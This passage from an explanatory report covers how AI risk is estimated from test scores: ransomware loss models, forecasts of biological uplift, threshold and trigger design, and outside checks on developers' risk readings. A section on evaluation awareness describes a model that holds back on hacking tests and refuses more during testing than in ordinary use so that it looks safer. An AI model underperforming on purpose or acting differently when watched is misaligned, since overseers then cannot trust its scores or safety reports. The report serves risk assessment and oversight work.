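The safeguard forecasts are the most useful part of the study for policymakers. Because the last two rows assume the same AI ability, the difference between them comes closer to estimating the safeguards' effect than a comparison of countries with and without safeguards would. Taken at face value, the safeguards reduce the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, which would prevent at least 850 deaths a year on average. However, the 0.4 percent figure combines measures that different groups control. AI companies can protect their models against *jailbreaks*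 (prompts that get around safeguards), while lawmakers can require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. Each group needs a separate estimate for the measure it controls.

The risk may not have risen to 1.5 percent when o3 matched the virologists, because participants who expected this to happen after 2030 may have imagined that AI would by then have many other dangerous abilities. In that case, the test score was a sign of a more dangerous world rather than the cause of the danger, and a model that reached the score early would be weaker evidence of that danger.

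A later survey gives this view some support. After o3 had met the condition, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists how likely a similar outbreak was in 2028. Their median forecast was still 0.3 percent. But this was a different group, the definition also covered outbreaks that caused 1 trillion dollars in damage, and some respondents may not have known about the o3 result.

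The same people also predicted the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI's abilities in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use language models from mid-2025.

| Novices who completed all three tasks | Median forecast | Result |
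|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 12% | 6.6% |
| Internet and language models | 27% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results was not statistically significant. Of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked how a future trial with newer models would change these estimates. If 25 percent of novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5 percent of those without it, the median risk would be 0.7 percent. If half of the novices succeeded, it would be 1.3 percent. But the forecasters' median prediction for the success rate with AI was only 7 percent in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. Earlier forecasters badly misjudged the virology test, so repeating the trial would be better than relying on these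 predictions.

### Precise questions and relevant questions

These biological forecasts illustrate a common trade-off in question design. Whether AI matches virologists on a particular test is a precise question that researchers can answer within weeks, but people disagree about what a "yes" means for the risk of an epidemic. The epidemic is the outcome that matters, but a year without one barely helps show which forecast was better, because the chance of such a year is 99.7 percent if the risk is 0.3 percent and 98.5 percent if the risk is 1.5 percent.

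A laboratory trial is a reasonable compromise. It takes longer and costs more than a written test, but it measures whether novices can do the physical work. Scale Labs and its partners found that non-experts with AI did better than trained experts on several computer-based biology benchmarks. An owner who saw only those results would probably expect AI to help novices much more in a laboratory than it did in Active Site's trial.

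Small differences in wording can matter as much as the choice of test. In the survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A ministry that planned support for displaced workers around the wrong date could be decades too early or too late. It would do better to ask about job losses in its own country under each policy it is considering.

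To check a draft question, its writer can imagine a "yes" after which the owner would not want to act, and a "no" after which the owner would. The company's question about cyberattacks fails the second check, because the answer could be "no" even if criminals had used the model, since nobody might find out. The company could ask forecasters how likely investigators are to discover the model's role, and allow for the attacks they would miss. It could also count attempted attacks that its own monitoring detects, which would give it more data, but it would have to estimate how many would have succeeded. If no precise version comes close to what the owner cares about, it is better to ask a panel of trusted forecasters the vague question, and their reasons, than to ask a precise question about something else.

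## Estimating harm from model test scores

In the vetting example, a score of 75 percent on a hacking test mattered only because forecasters had estimated how likely an attack would be at that score. Asking forecasters for that estimate directly is quick, but a single answer combines guesses about how many criminals would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. *Quantitative risk modelling* estimates each of these quantities separately and then combines them, so an owner can see which guess matters most.

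### From a tolerable harm to a pair of thresholds

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with the harm instead of the test. A developer first sets a risk tolerance, the level of risk it says it will not exceed. Ideally this is a probability multiplied by a severity, per year. If severity is hard to quantify, the tolerance can limit the probability of a described event, such as no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set these levels, as the US aviation regulator does when it allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They found no AI developer that had explicitly set its own risk tolerance.

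The tolerance has to apply to a clearly defined event. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the same system can look safe if that event is harm from a single interaction and dangerous if it is harm from any interaction during a year. If one conversation in 10 million leads to serious harm, a service with a billion conversations a year will cause about 100 such harms annually.

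The developer then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm, with an estimate for each step. The developer uses this model to convert the tolerance into thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A *key risk indicator* is a measurable stand-in for the size of a risk, such as a score on a hacking test. A *key control indicator* is a measurable stand-in for how well safeguards work, such as the share of misuse they stop. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold and the control indicator has not reached its own, development stops until it does.

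Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. Suppose a company will tolerate $100 million a year in added losses, and stopping a given share of misuse prevents the same share of harm. A model that would add $200 million without safeguards needs safeguards that stop half of all misuse, and one that would add $1 billion needs safeguards that stop 90 percent. If the company's best safeguards stop 80 percent, it can release only models that would add up to $500 million without them. Campos and colleagues expect that the available safeguards will often limit which models developers can release, because few safeguards exist against the most serious risks.

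Some test developers skip the risk model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) recommends a "safety score" of 0.6 on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, as its warning threshold for AI-assisted cyberattacks. This threshold is much easier to apply, but an owner cannot tell from it how much harm to expect at 0.6 or how strong safeguards must be to offset that harm.

### A ransomware model in six steps

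*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes how to build a risk model in six steps. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and gives the full working for one, ransomware attacks on small companies.

**Choose a scenario.** The team combined types of attacker, target and method into 560 possible scenarios. They kept those that were realistic, had mostly happened before and seemed likely to get worse with AI. In the ransomware scenario, groups of about ten criminals break into companies with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in internet-facing software. They copy each company's data, encrypt it and demand a ransom.

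**Divide it into quantities.** The model calculates

annual loss = number of groups × attempts per group × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success is the product of the chances for nine steps, because the attack fails if any of them fails.

The team estimated baseline damage, without AI, at $102 million a year by multiplying its most likely values of 10 groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4 percent chance of success per attempt and $0.8 million in damage per success. Many of these values rest on guesswork. To count the groups, the team assumed that 700 criminal groups rent ransomware from its makers and that 200 of them have about ten members. It then estimated that 40 percent of those 200 attack companies of this size, that 40 percent of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29 percent of those get in through this kind of flaw. This gives about ten groups, with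 a plausible range of 1 to 40.

To check the baseline, the team scaled up the implied ransom income to all ransomware criminals and got about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, which tracks cryptocurrency payments, reported $813 million for 2024. The baseline is therefore probably the right order of magnitude, although this check covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled loss. The rest is the cost of recovery.

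The team chose Cybench and BountyBench as indicators because their tasks were relevant and their scores had room to rise. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had found for rewards. In October 2025 the best available results were 55 percent on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. The team ranked the tasks by difficulty and converted each score into the hardest task that an AI system with that score could reliably solve. A test is sometimes a poor match for the quantity it is used to estimate. For example, the team uses Cybench scores to estimate the size of ransom payments, although it doubts that the two are closely related.

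**Estimating uplift.** *Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm from using an AI system. Nine cybersecurity experts answered questions of the form "If this is the hardest task an AI system can solve, how likely is a criminal group with full access to it to succeed at this step?" They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range, then discussed their answers and revised them. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) had earlier tried this for a single step of an attack, but a whole scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The team therefore also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five imaginary experts, and used only Claude's answers for the other eight scenarios.

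A *Monte Carlo simulation* produces a distribution of total annual losses. In each of 100,000 runs, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each quantity from that expert's range and multiplies the values.

The table shows the results for the ransomware scenario. The two columns with AI use Claude's estimates, and the ranges in brackets cover the middle 90 percent of values.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
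|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 (1–40) | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75–500) | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11.0% (0.4–15.1%) | 14.1% (1.3–17.6%) |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Annual loss if every input takes its most likely value | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Annual loss, simulated range | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

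The simulation's most likely annual loss with the AI of October 2025, $103 million, is not directly comparable to the $102 million baseline, because the two are calculated differently. The baseline is the product of the most likely inputs, and when several uncertain quantities are multiplied, the most common result is usually well below that product. Multiplying the most likely inputs in both cases gives $102 million for the baseline and $258 million with the AI. Murray and colleagues compare average losses instead, and find that the AI of October 2025 raises them in seven of the nine scenarios. They advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

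### What the estimate implies for safeguards

A company can use these figures to work out a pair of thresholds. Suppose again that it will tolerate $100 million a year in added losses, and that its model is the only one these criminals could use. At the October 2025 level, AI adds $156 million to the baseline, so safeguards would have to stop at least 36 percent of misuse. For a model that solves both tests, the added loss is $488 million, and safeguards would have to stop at least 80 percent.

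The simulated ranges make these requirements far less certain. At the top of either range, the safeguards would have to stop more than 90 percent of misuse. At the bottom, the total loss is lower than the baseline, so the company would need no safeguards.

Assuming that criminals have no other model overstates the company's own contribution. But the estimate covers only ransomware against small companies, and the tolerance may have to cover every scenario. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report that experts at a risk modeling workshop saw many current models as lower bounds, because nobody can model every route to harm.

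### Using the uncertainty to decide what to measure

A designer can compare how much each quantity could vary. At the October 2025 level, the top of the range for the chance of success is 34 times the bottom. The ratio is about 16 for the number of groups, 8 for the number of attempts and 7 for the cost of recovery. Running malicious code on the victim's computers is the most uncertain of the attack's nine steps, with a range of 10 to 92 percent. A controlled trial of that step with and without AI, against a typical small company's defences, would probably reduce the uncertainty more than another general test of hacking skill.

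The human experts disagreed more about the number of groups, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Claude's estimates of these quantities were up to 70 percent lower than theirs, and the humans expected much larger increases in total loss, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. If the humans are right, the next step is to measure criminal activity rather than AI. Police records could help, since the estimate of 700 criminal teams already relies on a report that one ransomware service, LockBit, had about 190 before the authorities disrupted it.

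Across all nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues found that the four main quantities contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Designers therefore have to repeat the comparison for their own scenario.

They should also check that the answer could change the decision. A company whose safeguards stop 97 percent of misuse would stay within the $100 million tolerance even at the top of both simulated ranges. It would do better to check whether the 97 percent figure is correct than to study criminals or run more hacking tests.

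### When the score is wrong

All of these calculations assume that the test score reflects what the model can do. One common problem is *saturation*, where models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them. In the ransomware study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best Cybench score, 55 percent, up from about 20 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier in 2025. The risk model has no level above solving every task, so it would estimate a loss of $590 million for the first model to do so and for any later one, however much more capable.

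A saturated test can identify a weak model but cannot show that a strong one is safe. Before adopting a test, a designer should check that its hardest tasks are well beyond the level at which the owner would act. Jackson and colleagues also see promise in open-ended tests that are closer to real attacks, such as the simulated computer networks that the UK AI Security Institute uses.

Scores can also be too high if a model's training data included the test, or too low if the testers fail to draw out its full ability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A model may also get stuck where a person could easily have helped, which matters for misuse because a criminal working with the model would provide that help. If a model could solve both tests but poor prompting made it score only as well as the best AI of October 2025, the owner would expect a loss of $258 million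 instead of $590 million. Testers can reduce this error by giving the model good tools and several attempts, and by reporting how hard they tried.

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can distort both indicators. A model that holds back on hacking tasks lowers the key risk indicator. If it also refuses harmful requests more often during tests than in ordinary use, it raises the key control indicator. Both errors make the model look safer, so neither indicator could be used to detect the error in the other. In its audit of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted how often this awareness affected the model's choices, but risk modelers would need to know how much it changed the scores to correct their models.

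An owner who doubts a score can instead give the ransomware model a probability for each level of ability. If there is a 20 percent chance that a model at the October 2025 level could actually solve both tests, the estimated loss becomes 0.8 × 258 + 0.2 × 590, or about $324 million. The 20 percent is also a judgement, but leaving it out amounts to assuming that the chance is zero.

### When experts have little to go on

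The link between test scores and uplift is harder to check than the baseline. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data connect the two, and some of the answers they collected were odd. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without considering the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

Claude's estimates also had problems. In two of the nine scenarios, they implied that the AI of October 2025 would reduce the expected loss. Claude explained that unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But its ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which left out some of the very large losses and so lowered the average. An owner who saw only the totals could mistake this for a real reduction in risk.

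Expert review can catch some errors. Murray and colleagues falsified three of 12 baseline probabilities and sent all 12 to a cybersecurity expert, who challenged the three false ones. However, the test involved only one expert and covered the part of the model with the most data.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that biosecurity experts lack the decades of incident records that cybersecurity experts can consult, and have to reason about attacks that have never happened. The lack of recent attacks does put an upper limit on the baseline. Replacing scarce experts with AI models saves time, but Jackson and colleagues warn of circularity, because the models making the estimates resemble the ones being assessed.

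Experts must also consider how the quantities affect one another. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt them. The ransomware model leaves out this connection, which makes its average loss too low. Including every such connection soon becomes impractical, because five quantities form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

### Whether to use numbers at all

Given these problems, an owner might prefer to ask a panel of experts whether a risk is acceptable and have them explain why in words. Some workshop participants doubted that detailed models were worth building with such poor data, because the detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophes against past ones, since none have occurred.

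Some harms are also hard to measure. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) gives discrimination and violations of human rights as examples, and warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, asks how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. A simulation cannot answer that question. Someone has to make that judgment before both harms can be included in a total in dollars, and the total does not show that they did.

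Quantitative models are only as valid as their assumptions, as *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) accepts, and their supporters do not claim that they are always more accurate. A panel that calls a risk "moderate" also makes assumptions about attackers and damage, but outsiders cannot see them. When the estimates are published separately, a critic can accept the number of attempts but dispute the chance of success.

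Supporters also argue that numerical predictions can be proved wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase losses tenfold and losses stay the same, its builders know to revise it, whereas a prediction that losses will rise "significantly" is hard to refute. Predictions of large effects are easier to test than predictions of small ones. In the ransomware scenario, the most likely values imply that losses rise by a factor of about 2.5. Surveys by the security company Sophos found that the average ransom payment rose by a factor of 2.6 in one year and halved in a later year. An effect of AI could easily go unnoticed among such swings, especially as incident reports rarely establish whether AI was responsible.

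A more persuasive reply is that a model can be wrong about the total and still be useful for comparing options. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), for example, uses a network of causes that includes defences, instead of following one attack step by step. If two such models give different estimates of the annual loss but rank the same safeguard first, a company can fund that safeguard with more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence if both models rely on the same few experts.

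How far to trust the estimates therefore depends on the decision. A rough risk model is probably good enough for choosing which safeguard to improve or which test to build, because many of its errors affect every option in the same way. Deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release requires an estimate of the total harm, and a range from $9 million to $1.7 billion will often include both acceptable and unacceptable losses. In that case, the owner can check whether the safeguards would be sufficient at the top of the range. If not, the decision requires judgement, and the owner should record the reasons for it. For harms such as discrimination, a written description of what would be unacceptable is more useful than an invented dollar figure.

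## Setting the level at which an indicator triggers action

Even after estimating the harm at each test score, the owner has to choose the score at which to act. For a model that already exists, the right score depends on how likely the owner thought the model was to be dangerous before the test, the losses from acting needlessly or failing to act, and how well the test separates dangerous models from safe ones. For an ability that is still growing, it also depends on how long the response takes.

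### Turning a probability into a score

The company in the release-or-hold example puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 10 percent before any test, and should hold the model whenever that chance is above 6 percent. To find out which results should change its choice, it needs the *likelihood ratio* of each result, which is how likely the result is from a dangerous model divided by how likely it is from a safe one. The calculation is simplest in odds (the chance that the model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe):

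odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio.

The company should hold if the odds after the result are above 0.06 / 0.94, which means that the likelihood ratio is above

(0.06 / 0.94) × (0.90 / 0.10) ≈ 0.57.

Any ratio below 1 is reassuring, because a safe model is then more likely than a dangerous one to produce the result. But a ratio of two-thirds lowers the chance that the model is dangerous only from 10 to 6.9 percent. That reassurance is too mild to justify release, so the company should still not release it.

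Suppose, with invented numbers, that safe models average 40 on a test and dangerous ones average 60, and that both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. A score of 50 is then equally likely from either kind of model. The cut-off is 47.2, where a score is 0.57 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. The table shows how the cut-off changes with the starting belief.

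| Chance of danger before the test | Hold if the likelihood ratio is above | Hold if the score is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.3 | 59.2 |
| 3% | 2.1 | 53.6 |
| 10% | 0.57 | 47.2 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 43.2 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 40.5 |

A company that copies another developer's cut-off is therefore also adopting that developer's starting belief and losses, which may not suit it.

Nobody has tested enough dangerous models to know their average score. As in the vetting example, an owner can instead ask experts how likely danger is at several scores, and set the cut-off where their estimates pass 6 percent. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) similarly propose using risk estimates to choose the level of ability that triggers safeguards, then testing for that ability because it is easier to measure than risk.

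Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, recommend adding a safety buffer that grows with measurement error. This advice is right for the company that starts at 10 percent. If the standard deviation were 15 points instead of 10, its cut-off would fall from 47.2 to 43.8. But for a company that starts at 1 percent, the cut-off would rise from 59.2 to 70.7, because a high score on a noisy test is weak evidence of danger. Both companies need a buffer against errors that push every score the same way. If scores come out 5 points too low because testers usually fail to draw out a model's full ability, the cut-off should also be 5 points lower.

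### Allowing for time

When an ability is growing, the owner has to act before it reaches the dangerous level. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company tests its models every three months, needs four months to install safeguards, and finds that the measured ability doubles every four months. In the worst case, the ability passes the trigger the day after a test. The company finds out three months later and finishes the safeguards four months after that. Over those seven months the ability grows by a factor of 2^(7/4), or about 3.4, so the trigger must sit at about 30 percent of the dangerous level. In general,

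trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−(test interval + lead time) / doubling time).

| Test interval | Lead time | Doubling time | Trigger, as a share of the dangerous level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 months | 4 months | 30% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 months | 42% |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 7 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 3.5 months | 25% |

Saving a month on testing shortens the lead time as much as saving a month on safeguards, so the company can cut time from whichever is easier to shorten. Caputo and colleagues suggest reducing the lead time by forecasting a model's abilities before training starts and preparing safeguards based on the forecast.

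The doubling time is the hardest of these inputs to know. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the length of task AI agents could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months for six years. With the test interval and lead time above, a seven-month doubling time would put the trigger at 50 percent of the dangerous level. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence that progress had sped up on three of four measures, including task length. Progress among reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was roughly two to three times as fast as among other models. If the true doubling time were 3.5 months and the company left its trigger at 50 percent, the ability would reach twice the dangerous level before the safeguards were ready.

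Epoch AI also found a one-off jump in performance when reasoning models arrived. A buffer sized for growth by a factor of 3.4 would not cover a larger jump between two tests. Caputo and colleagues recommend testing at several points during training, which would help catch such a jump.

The formula also needs a measure for which doubling makes sense, such as the length of a task. If agents become dangerous when they can complete 40-hour tasks, the trigger in the first row is 12 hours. But a score of 30 percent on a hacking test doesn't mean a model is 30 percent of the way to being dangerous. For a test like that, the owner has to estimate what a model would score seven months before it became dangerous, and set the trigger at that score.

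An early trigger will sometimes lead the owner to prepare for an ability that never appears. The action it sets off should therefore be modest, such as starting work on the safeguards, and the decision to hold a model should wait for a later trigger.

### Acting automatically or calling a review

A trigger can require either a stated action or a meeting to decide on one. In their safety policies, developers mostly promise actions, in the form of *if-then commitments*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a developer that promises stronger security, limits on deployment and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and use weapons of mass destruction. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the usual structure of its members' policies. The members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.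 A model that crosses a capability threshold gets a closer assessment, and the developer may deploy it or train it further only if safeguards bring the remaining risk below a second threshold.

The Forum argues that fixing the response in advance avoids both spending on safeguards too early and installing them too late. It also means that the owner makes the hard choice before knowing which product it would delay, and that engineers know what to build. Outsiders can check whether the owner kept its word, which they could not do if it had promised only to reconsider.

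Sarma and colleagues prefer triggers that prompt reassessment and warn against treating indicators as "trip wires". One reason is that AI systems have already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to last for years, yet no single milestone has changed policy much. They add that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute their significance once they are reached, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes the last point more narrowly, arguing that developers can set thresholds for current and near-future models but will find it difficult to anticipate which safeguards will suit far more capable ones.

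The argument from past milestones is weak. If no government had promised to act when an AI passed a bar exam, governments' inaction shows little about whether such a promise would have worked. The argument about circumstances is much stronger, especially for national strategy, where one indicator reading may be relevant to defence, employment and research at once. A company deciding how to protect a model's weights faces a narrower problem, and even Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to demonstrated abilities.

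Reviews also take time. If a review added a month to the seven months in the invented example, the trigger would have to fall from 30 to 25 percent of the dangerous level. A sensible compromise is to automatically start a reversible precaution that causes little disruption, and let a review decide whether to lift it. The time spent on the review then doesn't reduce safety, and people who want to proceed have a reason to hold it quickly.

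OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives some idea of how such a precaution affects research. On 7 August, OpenAI responded to early signs of Astra's cyberattack abilities by restricting the model to more secure research environments. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power given to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, and other models took up about 85 percent of what this freed. The precaution therefore left little computing power idle, but this also means that a trigger that restricts one model should not be expected to slow a company's research as a whole.

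### What counts as half of AI research

Sarma and colleagues propose a trigger for government planners that applies when "the percentage of AI research substantially automated by AI systems" exceeds 50 percent. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a second report with the same main title, estimated that in October the company's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks people gave them that would take a person two to four hours. The wording matters because a reader could easily take this figure to be four points short of the trigger, although it covers only delegated tasks of that length and not all AI research.

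The two percentages measure different things, because OpenAI's figure leaves out the work that researchers kept for themselves. If researchers delegated 40 percent of their work and agents completed 46 percent of that, agents would be doing about 18 percent of the research. If researchers instead delegated only the easiest 10 percent and agents completed 90 percent of that, the success rate would nearly double, but the share of research done by agents would halve. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise from 23 percent in March does not by itself show that agents became more capable.

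Several other published figures might also measure the automation of AI research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports two of them. Anthropic's model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. If each researcher also worked eight hours, agents accounted for about 85 percent of the combined hours.

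| Possible meaning of "automated" | Figure | Above 50%? |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated tasks of two to four hours that agents finish alone (OpenAI, October) | 46% | No |
| Delegated tasks of four to eight hours that agents finish alone (OpenAI, October) | 35% | No |
| Monitoring of training runs that agents complete alone (OpenAI, August to October) | 79% | Yes |
| Research and development that AI leads (Anthropic, August) | 26% | No |
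| Agents' share of hours worked (OpenAI, October) | About 85% | Yes |

Anthropic's measure comes closest to what Sarma and colleagues describe, because it covers all the work and weights tasks by human working time. However, it relies partly on ratings by Claude. It rose from under 1 percent in February, so a ministry that needs a year to revise its plans should probably act before it reaches 50 percent.

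To be usable, the trigger must specify whose research counts, how much human help is allowed, and how to weight the tasks. OpenAI points out that the tasks hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time as automation advances. If the weights were continually updated to match how researchers spend their time, AI could take over most of the original work while the measured share barely moved. The trigger could read, "If AI systems at any of three named developers complete, without human intervention, more than 50 percent of the research tasks that staff did in January 2026, weighted by the time staff then needed, the ministry will review its plan within 30 days." The list of tasks would need updating every year or two, since researchers take on new kinds of work.

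### Risk tiers and combined indicators

An owner with more than two options needs more than one trigger. Caputo and colleagues, reporting on a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose *risk tiers*, categories of expected harm with a response attached to each. For instance, a 1 percent chance of serious harm might be acceptable but a 5 percent chance unacceptable. Developers would classify a model before, during and after training, and again after release if, for example, someone found a new way around its safeguards. A company that would treat "risky" and "dangerous" models identically can merge those tiers.

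A regulator could require particular safeguards in each tier, or let the company choose any combination that reduces the risk enough. Caputo and colleagues think that letting companies choose encourages cheaper and better safeguards, but that requiring particular ones may be preferable when the science is immature or the regulator does not trust the company. For now, few developers can measure how much risk a safeguard removes, which favours fixed requirements for basics such as protecting model weights from theft.

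A trigger may depend on several indicators, and the rule for combining them can matter more than any single cut-off. Suppose the company from the release-or-hold example has three tests whose errors are independent, and each test flags 80 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of safe ones.

| The company holds the model if | Dangerous models held | Safe models held | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
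| One test, used alone, flags it | 80% | 10% | 15.1 |
| Any of the three flags it | 99.2% | 27.1% | 10.7 |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 2.8% | 8.6 |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | 0.1% | 26.0 |

Requiring all three flags is worse than using one test, although it may look more rigorous. The best rule depends on the size of the losses. If releasing a dangerous model caused a loss of 5,000 units instead of 500, the company should hold the model back after a single flag. Combining the tests would help less than the table suggests if they shared a weakness, such as the model being able to recognise them as tests.

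Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found similar problems when they tested eight criteria for alerting authorities on ten documented AI incidents and variations on them. At the peak of one incident, the AI system Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour. Each image on its own might rate as a minor or moderate harm, so a trigger applied to one case at a time would miss the scale of the harm. Their criteria avoided this by grouping cases with a common cause. They also found that two incidents reached severity level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none, and their scale had no way to add the categories together.

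Some triggers depend on facts that the people who must act cannot observe. Gomez and colleagues point out that California's law on advanced AI treats the theft of model weights as a critical incident only if death, injury or property damage follows. The developer can detect the theft but will rarely learn what the thieves did next. For harms that occur continuously, Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on an abnormal change. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A trigger that responded to any such case would always be on, whereas a sudden rise in the rate would show the company that something had changed.

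### Pressure on the threshold

Once a score has consequences, people have a reason to influence it. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a public leaderboard, where a high score is good publicity. On a risk indicator, the developer gains from a low score, and the easiest way to get one is to test less thoroughly. This is harder to detect than tuning, because a low score from weak testing looks the same as one from a weak model.

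A sharp cut-off makes it more tempting for a developer to shave points off a model's score. In the invented example, a model that scores 48 has a 6.9 percent chance of being dangerous and one that scores 46 has a 4.8 percent chance, yet the company is allowed to release only the second. An intermediate tier, such as release to selected partners, reduces what a developer gains by shaving the score.

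Competition adds to this pressure, which Caputo and colleagues expect to be most severe for the most capable systems. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), companies' policies generally do not specify the tests that would detect when a threshold has been crossed, which leaves companies free to choose a convenient one. Specifying the test, the tools available to the model and the number of attempts when setting the trigger would remove most of that freedom.

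Someone other than the developer should also check the reading. Anthropic said in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it called it plausible that the speedup had exceeded that factor. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's own estimate of 1.9, which covers progress on clearly defined tasks, had a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the trigger were set at exactly 2, these figures would not show whether Anthropic had reached it.

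A trigger should specify how strong the evidence of a crossing must be, as well as the threshold itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. That judgement would trigger action under a rule that requires only a plausible crossing, but not under one that requires proof. The first rule suits early warnings, where the response is modest, and the second is easier to defend when the response is to stop a major project.

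Outside checks also have limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers learned METR's conclusions but could not follow much of the reasoning. That is workable if everyone has agreed beforehand to accept the verifier's verdict, but much less so otherwise. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes Anthropic's plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Using several would make the verdict depend less on any one group's judgement or relationship with the company.

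### Revising and retiring a trigger

Triggers go out of date as tests become too easy, progress speeds up or safeguards improve. But an owner who can change a trigger at any time can change it to avoid acting. The simplest protection is to revise triggers on a fixed schedule, before the next reading is known, and to require more evidence for loosening a trigger than for tightening it. Caputo and colleagues propose something similar for safety buffers, with a higher burden of proof for shrinking them in the higher tiers.

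Competitors' behaviour is the most contentious reason for a revision. According to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 description, OpenAI's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival had released a similarly capable model without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would also have to announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The Forum acknowledges that judging each model against what is already available can lead to "risk creep", in which small increases in risk build up, as they can with successive open-weight releases. But a developer that never adjusts may lose business to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. It is probably better to keep the trigger fixed and let competitors' actions influence only the response, so that the public can still see that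 a model has reached the level even if the developer does less about it.

When a new test replaces an old one, the owner should run both on the same models for a while. Otherwise a change in method could look like a change in risk, or hide one. The owner should retire a trigger once its response has become permanent. For example, if a company now keeps every model's weights under its strongest security, a reading that used to prompt that security no longer changes what the company does.

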